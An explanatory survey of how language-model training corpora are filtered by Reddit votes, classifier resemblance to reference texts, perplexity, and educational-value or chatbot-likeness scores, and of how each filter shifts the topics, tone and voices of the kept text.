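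Votes can also reach a corpus indirectly, when developers train quality classifiers on WebText or on upvoted Reddit answers. And they can reach an assistant without filtering any text. Anthropic tried this in 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained preference models on vote order. A preference model reads a text and gives it a single number, r, for how good it is. Developers can then use that number as a reward during post-training. Each training example was a pair of texts, and training lowered the loss

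L = log(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better))

which falls as the better text's number rises above the other's.

Askell and colleagues took 1.1 million pairs of comment chains from Reddit. The chains in each pair differed only in their last comment, and the one whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. Another 5.8 million pairs were answers to the same question on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one if the asker had accepted it. Answers with 7 and 9 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair, but answers with 7 and 15 can. A further 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, where the version of a page after an editor had undone suspected vandalism counted as better.

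Comparing two replies in one conversation holds the topic constant, which a vote threshold doesn't do. Training on these pairs helped the larger models learn later preference tasks, such as judging summaries, from fewer examples. When Askell and colleagues replaced the ranking with plain labels of good and bad, accuracy with 500 examples was about 5 percentage points higher. They suspect that a model trained on the ranking has to unlearn some of it afterwards. If they are right, crowd rankings of text differ noticeably from the rankings used in those later tasks.

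### What voters look at

WebText's rule assumes that a vote on a post carries information about the linked page. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, tested how often voters open what they vote on. They recruited 309 Reddit users to install a browser extension that recorded every click, page load and vote for a year ending in July 2016. These users voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening either the content or the comments. Nearly a third of participants opened either one before less than 20% of their votes, and only about 17% did so before at least 80%.

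The participants were volunteers, and some of the posts were presumably jokes or pictures that users could view without clicking. Some voters may also have read the article elsewhere. But the data come from the period WebText covers, and they suggest that many of the votes WebText relied on were cast by people who had read only the headline.

This weakens the link between votes and the tone of a page. Suppose a post's score correlates at 0.2 with how emotional its headline is, and emotional headlines correlate at 0.5 with emotional articles. If voters respond only to the headline, the score's correlation with the article's tone is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. On the bell-curve assumption, keeping the top half of posts would then raise the emotional intensity of the headlines by 0.16 standard deviations, but that of the articles, which go into the corpus, by only 0.08.

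### Why most comments score low

A score below three usually means that hardly anyone voted. *Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015) reports that slightly more than half of all Reddit comments have exactly one point, the author's own, and only 5% have less. So fewer than one in ten of the comments that a threshold of three removes were voted below their starting score. Some of those at exactly one may have had upvotes and downvotes that cancelled out, but most went unnoticed.

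The proportions are different in busy threads. In *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, Tran and Ostendorf (2016) counted the comments that scored zero or below in threads with at least 100 comments. These made up 7.5% of comments in a community where women answer questions, 20.8% in the politics community and 23.6% in the world news community. A vote threshold removes more disliked writing from political arguments than from most other conversations.

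For any comment, the expected score is

E[score] = 1 + n(u − d)

where n is the number of people who see it, u the share of them who vote it up and d the share who vote it down. Approval affects only u and d. If 1% of a hundred readers upvote one comment and 10% of ten readers upvote another, their expected scores are the same, and the score alone can't show which of the two people liked more.

Visibility makes a large difference near a low threshold. Suppose readers like two comments equally and downvote neither, and upvotes arrive at random. If the first comment gets one upvote from other people on average, it has a 26% chance of getting the two it needs. If the second has twice as many readers, its chance is 59%.

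Several things besides merit determine how many people see a comment or post. Jaech and colleagues note that early comments tend to score higher because more people have a chance to respond to them. Hessel and Lee (2019) point out in *Something's Brewing!* that Reddit shows higher-rated posts to more users. Glenski and colleagues found that their participants were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth.

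Jaech and colleagues also tested how much a comment's wording helps predict its karma. They took sets of ten comments written one after another in the same thread and trained a program to pick the one that received the most karma. Random guessing was right 15 to 19% of the time, depending on the community. A program that used only the timing and the reply structure was right 22 to 31% of the time. Adding dozens of features of the text and its author raised accuracy in four communities and lowered it in the other two, with results ranging from 23 to 29%.

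A comment's wording is a better predictor of whether people will dislike it than of whether it will become a hit. A program could tell comments with positive karma from those with negative karma 80% of the time on average, but could tell high scores from middling ones only 62% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

When Jaech and colleagues mapped words by the reactions they attracted, words such as "you" were associated with negative responses, while words that writers use for themselves, such as "I" and "my", were associated with getting no reply at all. A comment that gets no replies probably gets few votes too. If so, a threshold of three affects tone by removing personal writing more often than other writing, because readers pass over it even though they don't object to it.

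Dolma's second reason for its threshold, removing heated exchanges, therefore looks weaker than its first. The threshold would mostly remove comments that were late, deeply nested or unremarkable.

### Early votes and heavy voters

People also vote differently once they can see how others have voted. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, according to MIT News, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments. Some comments received an upvote as soon as they appeared, some a downvote, and a control group neither. The artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The size of the effect depended on the topic.

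Downvotes didn't accumulate in the same way. Readers who saw one were also more likely than usual to vote the comment up, which the researchers called a "correction effect", UPI (2013) reported. Because the votes were random, these effects didn't reflect the quality of the comments. Aral told MIT News that it is normally hard to separate high quality from social influence, because a good score may have come from a few lucky early votes.

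A later experiment on Reddit had a similar result. Glenski and Weninger randomly gave 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote between September 2013 and January 2014, and checked the scores four days later. A single vote had a big impact, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. WebText drew on posts from the same years. If a post has two karma, one chance upvote is enough to put the linked page into the corpus, even if it doesn't influence later voters.

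This kind of chance adds noise to scores, which weakens the correlation between score and tone. It pushes tone in a particular direction only if herding is stronger for some kinds of writing, which is possible because herding varies by topic.

A small share of users also casts most of the votes. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) used nearly two million votes from Reddit users who had chosen to make their voting public. The most active 10% cast 86% of the votes. In Glenski's sample, about half of the users voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions with the site. Reddit's users also weren't typical of the public. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures for 2016 in which 71% of users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

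A score also doesn't represent what each member likes. He and colleagues tried to predict how particular users would vote, and the community's majority vote was right only 66% of the time. A model that was also given those users' past votes was right 82% of the time.

### What highly upvoted comments have in common

*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of what Reddit rewards. The researchers collected 16,000 comments from 80 popular communities, taking 100 from each community in 2016 and 100 in 2022. Every comment scored above the 95th percentile for its community. They excluded comments by moderators and known bots, and comments that authors or moderators had deleted.

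They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each comment, the comment it replied to, and a description of the community, and asked for up to three keywords explaining why people had upvoted the comment. After merging similar keywords, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

| Value | Communities, 2016 | Communities, 2022 | Share of all 16,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 80 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 42% |
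| Relatability | 77 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 48% |

In 2022, humour appeared in every community except a legal advice forum. Brevity appeared in all 80 communities in 2016 but was less widespread in 2022. Prosocial behaviour, which covers politeness, compassion and positivity, appeared in 56 communities in 2016 and 49 in 2022. In 135 cases the model found no reason for the upvotes, most often because the comment contained offensive language.

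Two people checked the labels on 160 comments and judged 77% of them correct. They disagreed most about whether a comment was "relatable", so the figure for relatability is the less reliable of the two in the table. A more serious problem is that Goyal and colleagues extracted values only from popular comments. Jokes may be nearly as common among comments that nobody upvoted. Without that comparison, the table describes popular comments but doesn't show that voters selected them for being funny.

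In their analysis of prosocial language, Goyal and colleagues did compare highly upvoted comments with others. For each community and year, they sampled up to 2,500 highly upvoted comments and the same number from below the 70th percentile. They used existing classifiers to score each comment for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and combined the scores into one measure. They then estimated an odds ratio for each community. A ratio below one means that more prosocial comments were less likely to be in the highly upvoted group.

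The ratio was below one in 76.3% of the communities with statistically significant results in 2016, and in 82% of them in 2022. The listed exceptions imply counts of 45 of 59 communities and 41 of 50. The rest of the 80 communities showed no clear relationship. Prosocial comments did much better than others in a few communities, including science and cute-animal forums in 2016.

Low visibility could produce the same result even if Reddit's users don't punish kindness. People often write "thank you" or "I agree" late in a conversation and deep in a thread, where few others will read it. Goyal and colleagues didn't control for timing or position, and they describe their study as descriptive rather than causal.

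He and colleagues offer a hint that visibility is part of the explanation. Their system selects posts by the estimated share of members who would approve, so a post doesn't need a large audience to do well. As they raised the required share in a community for teenagers, the selected posts became more prosocial. The examples they print with estimated approval above 80% include a drawing of a dog that had just died and photographs marking a year of recovery from anorexia. This evidence comes from a handful of posts, not comments, but it fits the idea that people approve of warm writing when they see it.

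In research on articles, Berger and Milkman (2012) found that viral media tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety, according to Gururangan and colleagues' summary. This differs from Goyal's result about humour and relatability, but the two may be compatible, because people share articles with others who haven't seen them and upvote comments in a conversation they are already reading. Berger and Milkman's result is probably the better guide to WebText, which consists of linked pages, and Goyal's to Reddit comments.

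Voters also reward conformity to a community's style. Tran and Ostendorf built a statistical model of each community's style, using mostly common words and grammatical patterns, and compared it with discussion threads from that community. In all eight communities, threads closer to the usual style had higher karma, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.53. Closeness to the community's usual topics did not show the same pattern, and often went with lower karma. The style models were trained only on comments with positive scores, so the result is somewhat circular, but it suggests that selecting by votes makes the writing within each community more uniform, whatever its usual tone.

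### Training a model on popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what popular text does to a model. They took four post-trained models and trained them further on posts from Twitter, now X. One set of posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The other had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. Every model then went through instruction tuning again.

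The tests included a multiple-choice personality questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 64 for agreeableness after training on the popular posts and 75 after training on the ignored ones. Its narcissism scores were 47 and 22, respectively. It also reasoned worse after training on the popular posts, answering 57% of hard science questions correctly instead of 72%.

The personality results are less consistent than those pairs suggest. For psychopathy, the model scored 76 after training on the popular posts and 40 after training on the ignored ones, but an even mixture of the two gave 29, and the original model had scored 2. Most kinds of further training on tweets seem to have changed this score. The popular posts were also much shorter than the ignored ones, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of popularity from that of length. Xing and colleagues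 report that popularity predicted the damage better than length did when they looked at the two separately.

The study compared popular posts, defined as the top 3% by engagement, with posts that had no reaction at all, a far sharper contrast than a vote threshold creates. Twitter engagement also has no equivalent of a downvote, so a post that attracted 500 furious replies counted as popular.

### From high scores to a threshold of three

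Goyal, Berger and Milkman, and Xing all studied very popular text, while WebText and Dolma required a score of only three. A threshold that low can have little effect on the share of a trait, even one that is common in the most popular text. Suppose the threshold keeps the top 30% of comments, and jokes make up 42% of the top 5%, as Goyal's labels suggest, and 20% of the other 95%. Jokes would then make up 21% of all comments and 24% of those kept. Dolma's 500-character minimum would probably lower the share of jokes by more than the vote threshold raised it, because comments that win votes by being funny are often a single line.

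The evidence on anger seems to conflict. Berger and Milkman associate anger with wide sharing, while Soldaini and colleagues associate emotionally charged exchanges with low scores. Both could be right if anger divides voters, so that angry comments get either very high or very low scores. The following figures are hypothetical.

| Score | Calm comments | Angry comments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 10% | 35% |
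| 1 or 2 | 55% | 35% |
| 3 to 99 | 33% | 26% |
| 100 or more | 2% | 4% |

Angry comments are twice as likely as calm ones to reach 100 points, but slightly less likely to reach three (30% against 35%). If 10% of the pool is angry, angry comments make up 18% of those with at least 100 points, but only 8.7% of those with at least three. A threshold of three therefore makes the corpus slightly calmer, although someone who studied only the most popular comments would conclude that votes make it angrier.

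Real comments may well behave like this. Tran and Ostendorf found far more comments at zero or below in politics and world news, where arguments are most likely, than in the other communities. Posts probably behave differently. Hessel and Lee studied posts with at least 30 comments, discarded the few with more downvotes than upvotes, and labelled the most divisive quarter of the rest as controversial. Even these averaged 66 to 72% upvotes, depending on the community. A post with 100 votes, 66 of them upvotes, scores about 32 and passes easily, even though a third of voters downvoted it.

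So a threshold of three probably lets through divisive links that attract a crowd, as in WebText, while removing a larger share of divisive comments, as in Dolma. This is inferred from who gets voted down, since none of these studies measured anger both above and below the threshold. The archive of Reddit posts that Soldaini and colleagues filtered includes comments at every score, so a researcher could replace the hypothetical figures in the table with real ones without training a model.

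## Selecting by resemblance to reference texts and by perplexity

Many web pages have never been posted on Reddit, so they have no votes to filter by. Developers score these pages by how closely they resemble a reference corpus, a set of texts the developers already trust. Some train a classifier to tell the reference corpus from ordinary web pages. Others train a language model on the reference corpus and measure how well it predicts each page.

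### GPT-3's classifier

OpenAI used a classifier to build the training data for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that they started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and ended with 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. The classifier's examples of good text came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web, and its examples of bad text were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. Nobody judged individual pages, so a well-written page from the crawl still counted as a bad example.

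The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies the count of each word in a page by a learned weight and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁ is the count of the first word, w₁ is its weight and b is a constant. Words more common in the reference texts than in the crawl tend to get positive weights. Each use of a word multiplies the odds that the page belongs to the reference corpus by a fixed factor. Suppose a page scores 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and each use of "gonna" halves the odds. Adding the word three times lowers the odds to 1.125 and the score to 0.53.

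If an ideal classifier is trained on equal amounts of reference and crawl text, the odds it gives a page show how many times more common such pages are in the reference corpus than in the crawl. A low score therefore means that the reference corpus contains relatively few such pages, which could be true of an excellent page.

OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on the reference texts themselves, which made up about 40% of the training text. An enlarged WebText supplied 22%, two book collections 8% each and Wikipedia 3%. The other 60% came from Common Crawl pages that OpenAI had selected for resembling the reference texts. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

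### How steeply the sampling rule selects

OpenAI didn't set a fixed cutoff. For each page, its software drew a random number and kept the page if

np.random.pareto(9) > 1 − score

Brown and colleagues chose the exponent of 9 to keep mostly high-scoring pages while still including some that were unlike the reference texts. They also matched it to the scores that their classifier gave WebText.

The name of the function is misleading. A number drawn from a classical Pareto distribution, with its usual minimum of 1, would let every page through. But the documentation for NumPy, the Python library that provides the function, explains that it draws from the Lomax distribution, which starts at zero. NumPy gives the density for exponent a as a / (x + 1)^(a+1). Integrating that from 1 − s upwards gives the chance of keeping a page with score s:

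P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, used the same rule with a gentler exponent of 3 for their own open corpus.

| Score | Chance of keeping, exponent 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of keeping, exponent 3 (The Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| 0.9 | 42.4% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Under GPT-3's rule, a page with a score of 0.9 is 217 times as likely to be kept as a page with a score of 0, compared with six times under the Pile's rule. If 90% of a pool scored 0 and 10% scored 0.9, the zero-scoring pages would make up 4% of the corpus under GPT-3's rule and 60% under the Pile's. To undo GPT-3's selection by weighting, a researcher would have to count each remaining zero-scoring page 512 times.

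Brown and colleagues report that their reweighting lowered the model's loss on a range of outside texts. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested the limits of this kind of selection by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on text filtered with exponents from 1 to 8. According to Gururangan and colleagues' summary, aggressive filtering made the models worse at later tasks. A shortage of data can't explain the decline, because the stricter settings drew on more of the crawl so that each model still got 40 gigabytes of text. Past some point, text that more closely resembles the reference corpus seems to be no more useful for training.

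### Perplexity against Wikipedia

Researchers at Facebook measured resemblance to Wikipedia without a classifier. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained a simple language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages. The model estimates the probability of each token from the four before it. They then calculated the perplexity of web text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | preceding tokens))

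where n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Because the formula averages logarithms, a few very unexpected tokens have a large effect. If one token in ten had a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity would rise to 251. Slang, misspellings and unusual names can all do this to a page that is otherwise ordinary.

Wenzek and colleagues sorted the pages in each language from lowest to highest perplexity and split them into three equal parts, the head, middle and tail. Journalism and other well-written text ended up in the head. The tail contained lists of keywords, but also blog comments written the way people speak and specialist forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues considered some of this text useful and did not delete anything based on its score. Later developers discarded the pages with the highest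 perplexity.

The perplexity band a developer keeps should make a big difference to the prose. A page can have low perplexity because it uses plain encyclopedic sentences, or stock phrases like those in a legal notice. The high band mixes junk with slang and technical talk. Keeping the middle band removes the most formulaic and the most unusual writing. Perplexity doesn't measure emotion directly, so a furious essay in standard English could have a lower perplexity than a cheerful text message.

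Wenzek and colleagues tested the bands by training word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, separately on each third of the English text. Vectors trained on the head answered 78% of a set of word analogies correctly, compared with 74% for the middle and 62% for the tail.

### Experiments with perplexity pruning

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) later found the opposite about the lowest-perplexity band in *When Less is More*. They split 7.6 billion tokens from a 2022 crawl into passages of 2,048 tokens. They ranked the passages by perplexity, using reference models with up to 52 billion parameters, and kept the lowest, middle or highest 10, 30, 50 or 70%. They then trained at least nine new models per variant, each with 124 million parameters, on the selected passages.

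Training on the middle band worked best, and training on the lowest band worked worst. With the largest reference model, training on the middle half of the passages lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and the middle 30% did nearly as well. The advantage over random selection also held for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

This result is compatible with CCNet's. Marion and colleagues had already removed repetitive pages and those with too many symbols, so their high band probably contained less junk than CCNet's tail. Their best reference models were also trained on web-scale data, so low perplexity meant that a passage was typical of the web in general and not just of Wikipedia. And their test set came from the same crawl, so a model trained only on the most predictable passages would have been poorly prepared for the rest. The reference text matters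 as well as the band. When Marion and colleagues compared small reference models trained on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, the Wikipedia one led to better selections, by at most 0.69%.

*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a much smaller model could be used to choose the training data for a larger one. In the version published in 2025, selecting text with a 125-million-parameter model raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average benchmark performance by up to 2.04 points. The larger model also matched the performance of one trained on unfiltered data in as little as about 69% of the steps. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the reasoning as the reverse of CCNet's: text that the small model predicts poorly may contain the most information. Two developers who both say they filter by perplexity could therefore be selecting opposite kinds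 of prose.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, compared perplexity filtering with six other methods and got the best results from fastText, a fast classifier that works on words and short phrases. It kept the 10% of documents that the classifier scored as most similar to a reference corpus, which was different from GPT-3's. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also uses a fastText classifier and keeps the top 10% of tokens, but selects for resemblance to benchmark questions.

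### What GPT-3's filter did to school newspapers

None of these experiments measured tone. Gururangan and colleagues came closer by rebuilding GPT-3's classifier and applying it to writing by American teenagers. They trained it on 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a books corpus and the WebText replica as good examples, and 240 million words from Common Crawl as the contrast. The rebuilt classifier told the two groups apart with 92% accuracy.

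They then scored 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by the newspapers of 1,410 high schools. School papers suited this purpose because they contain news, opinion and personal writing, and because the researchers could match each school to census data on its area. But the schools all used the same website template, and the writers were amateurs, so the sample doesn't represent schools in general or the web.

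The articles scored lower than professional news. A graduating student's profile, with a favourite memory and advice for younger students, scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the footballer Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

Gururangan and colleagues ran a regression on 10,000 opinion articles to separate the effects of topic and style. The regression estimates how much each feature changes the score while the others stay the same.

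| Feature of the article | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Topic: Trump and the election | +35 |
| Topic: sports | +25 |
| Topic: people, women and media | +20 |
| Topic: music | +11 |
| Topic: films | +6 |
| Topic: school and college | −4 |
| Topic: Christmas, clothes and holidays | −6 |
| Twice as many tokens | +9 |
| Contains a first- or second-person pronoun | −5 |

The topic figures are relative to articles about food. Third-person pronouns had no significant effect. All the features together explained about a third of the variation in scores.

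The pronoun penalty is the most direct evidence that this kind of filter selects against a personal style, because the regression compares articles of similar topic and length. The penalty is small compared with the topic effects, but GPT-3's steep sampling rule would magnify it. A page whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.85 because of its pronouns would have a 28% chance of being kept instead of 42%. A fall from 0.50 to 0.45 would cut the chance from 2.6% to 1.9%. However, the regression doesn't separate "I" from "you", so it's unclear whether the classifier was responding to personal stories or to direct address.

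Scores also varied with a school's location. In a regression on 968 schools, average scores were higher for larger schools, public schools, and schools in places with more graduates, more expensive homes and more city dwellers. The individual effects were modest. Doubling home values, or raising the share of adults with degrees by 17 percentage points, was associated with a one-point increase in the average score.

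These effects add up when schools differ on all of these factors. One school might have 2,000 students in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 250 students in a fully rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 14 points between them. Even so, all these factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The effect of home values also stopped being significant when the researchers added either students' race or local voting to the model.

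### Quality and language ideology

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with other standards of good writing, including factual reliability. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores (p = 0.085). This is convincing because, with samples this large, that p-value corresponds to a gap of at most about 2 percentage points between the shares of reliable and unreliable articles falling below any given score. An article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

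For 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while those on whether to travel in a group averaged 0.05. This may be partly because the travel question tended to draw out personal experiences, but such a large gap probably also reflects vocabulary.

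Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than amateur fan fiction. A filter like this could therefore make verse and dialogue rarer in a corpus, even with no rule about either.

Gururangan and colleagues interpret the results through language ideology, sociolinguists' term for the often unspoken beliefs about language that people use to justify how society treats different ways of writing and speaking. One example is the belief that standard English is clearer or more correct than a dialect. Like Soldaini and colleagues, they consider the choice of good examples ideological, and they conclude that no corpus can be truly general-purpose.

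A developer could reasonably defend using the filter because its purpose was to clear spam and boilerplate out of a crawl, not to find truth or literary merit, and Brown and colleagues judged it by the model's loss. But that doesn't justify calling its output "high quality". The news comparison shows how misleading the label can be, because someone who hears that a model learned from high-quality text would expect the text to be more reliable than average.

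### Ten filters on ten million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) went beyond school newspapers and studied 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their owner. They used that page to identify the owner's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation. Then they ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from each site. Four were classifiers like GPT-3's with different reference texts, one was CCNet's Wikipedia perplexity model, one was a set of simple rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, and four were language detectors.

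This study and the school newspaper study measured scores on existing text without training a language model, so any effect on how a model writes is an inference.

Lucy and colleagues looked at what would happen if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages or removed only the bottom 10%. If a filter treated a topic neutrally, 10% of that topic's pages would be in the top group and 10% in the bottom group.

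| Reference texts | Topics most often kept in the top 10% | Topic most often removed in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (as for GPT-3) | News 27%, film 24% | Homes 21% |
| Reddit-linked pages | News 32%, books 20% | Property 20% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News 28%, clubs 23% | Blogs 21% |
| Wikipedia | Research 26%, film 25% | Cleaning and repairs 22% |
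| Wikipedia, by perplexity | Law 24%, research 20% | Fashion 24% |

The topics a filter favors depend partly on its reference texts. A classifier trained on Reddit's news-heavy links gives news sites high scores, while one trained on Wikipedia favors science and entertainment. They also depend on the method. The Wikipedia classifier and the perplexity model, which is also based on Wikipedia, ranked topics quite differently, with a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity model's ranking was much closer to a language detector's (0.86), probably because both give low scores to lists of product names.

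The copy of GPT-3's classifier scored 90% of pages below 0.19. If OpenAI's original gave similar scores, its sampling rule would have kept less than 0.5% of those pages, and most of the corpus would have come from the top 10%. The results for the top 10% are therefore the better guide to what GPT-3 learned from.

Occupations showed the same pattern as topics. The classifier based on Reddit links put 43% of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. For all five filters in the table, pages by people in more prestigious occupations tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23 across occupations. These correlations are weak and may largely reflect the subjects that people in each job write about. Among occupations with high scores, pages that used more of the job's own vocabulary scored higher.

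When Lucy and colleagues put all the factors into one regression, topic often had a stronger effect than location or type of owner. Longer pages also scored higher. Location had little effect on the four classifiers' scores, but the language detectors gave lower scores to pages from Asia, even on the same topics. Some of those pages mixed English with another language, and the detectors also misclassified English text containing foreign names as non-English.

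### Do these filters remove personal voices?

The pronoun penalty and CCNet's tail of chatty blog comments suggest that selecting by resemblance removes personal writing. However, Lucy and colleagues found that individuals scored higher than organisations. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors.

| Reference texts | Individuals' pages in the top 10% | Organisations' pages in the top 10% | Topics in which individuals scored significantly higher |
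|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 15% | 8% | 92% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 14% | 9% | 86% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| Wikipedia | 12% | 9% | 60% |
| Wikipedia, by perplexity | 12% | 9% | 94% |

With the copy of GPT-3's classifier, individuals' share of the pages would rise from 25% to 37%, partly because organisations run most online shops and product catalogues. Organisations' pages also tend to be shorter and more repetitive than individuals' pages on the same topic. The gap between individuals and organisations remained within topics for every filter except the one based on Wikipedia's citations.

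So these filters don't simply remove personal voices, at least if that means writing by individuals. But an individual's website isn't necessarily personal in tone. Many of the individuals were artists, photographers, writers and consultants, who often use their sites to find work. Lucy and colleagues recorded who ran each site, not whether the sampled page was intimate, emotional or in the first person. Their method also leaves out most forum posts and comments, which don't come with a description of the author.

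Some of the more domestic writing did score badly. The Wikipedia classifier put about 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "mama", "momma" or "mommy" in its bottom tenth. The copy of GPT-3's classifier put 16% of blog pages in its top tenth and 16% in its bottom tenth, so a filter like that would strongly affect which blogs survived without making blogs rarer.

A filter can penalise first-person writing among individuals' pages and still increase its share of the corpus. Suppose individuals write 25% of a pool, half of it in the first person, and organisations never use the first person. The filter passes 12% of individuals' first-person pages, 18% of their other pages and 8% of organisations' pages, which matches the observed rates of 15% for individuals and 8% for organisations. First-person pages would rise from 12.5% of the pool to about 15% of the kept corpus. A model trained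 on that corpus might say "I" slightly more often by default.

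## Selecting by educational value and by likeness to chatbot answers

OpenAI and Facebook used Wikipedia, books and Reddit links as examples of good text partly because these collections already existed. Later developers chose examples closer to what they wanted a model to do well. The two best-documented filters of this kind were released in 2024. The FineWeb-Edu filter selects pages that a language model would rate as useful for teaching, and the DCLM filter selects pages that read like a chatbot's answers. Both raise benchmark scores, but the FineWeb-Edu filter makes personal and conversational writing rarer in the training data, while the DCLM filter makes it more common.

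### How FineWeb-Edu rates a page

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu by keeping 1.3 trillion of the FineWeb corpus's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. They had Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, rate a sample of pages for educational value. Rating the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a classifier with about 110 million parameters to predict the large model's ratings and used it to score every page.

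*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the rating instructions. Under these instructions, the large model adds up points for a page's usefulness in teaching "from primary school to grade school levels".

| Points | What the page offers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| 2 | Material that bears on education but may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent |
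| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula, set out coherently, as in a textbook's introduction |
| 4 | Substantial teaching material in a clear and consistent style, like a textbook chapter |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching material that is easy to follow, with nothing complex or off the subject |

Developers usually set the cutoff at 3, though stricter ones use 4. Random FineWeb pages average only 1.19. The classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, roughly 400 words, so it presumably scores a long page by its opening.

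The instructions call for clear, coherent writing that resembles a textbook, so a page's style can affect its score. They don't mention emotion, certainty or opinions, but a letter about a bereavement would probably get 0 or 1 however well written it was.

### DCLM's examples of good text

DCLM's filter is simpler. According to *DataComp-LM*, its fastText classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by OpenAI's GPT-4, and from high-scoring posts in Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a subreddit where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier in effect learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, and scores a page by the average. The pairs let it detect phrases such as "for example", but it cannot check whether an explanation is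 right.

The earlier steps and the filter's 10% cutoff reduce a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6% of the pool. The DCLM team compared reference texts and cutoffs by training models with 7 billion parameters. They scored the models on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 100.

| Examples of good text | Share kept | Score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 |
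| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (as for GPT-3) | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 |

Changing only the reference texts, from GPT-3's to chatbot answers and ELI5 posts, added 3.5 points. The team also found that people's judgements of quality were of little use for identifying good training data.

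This filter brings in two influences from outside the web crawl. The ELI5 posts needed votes, which depend on visibility as well as approval. The OpenHermes answers come from a model that had already been post-trained. A base model trained on the selected pages could therefore sound a little like an assistant before its own post-training, though nobody in the DCLM project measured this.

### Which corpora use these filters

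Many open corpora and models from 2025 and 2026 use one of these two designs. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give as examples Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, whose classifiers closely follow FineWeb-Edu's, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 model. Olmo 2 was trained on text chosen by DCLM's classifier, and Dolma 3's classifier was trained on similar examples. The method is also spreading to other languages. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) modelled a German filter on FineWeb-Edu's, and their filter kept 6.1% of documents.

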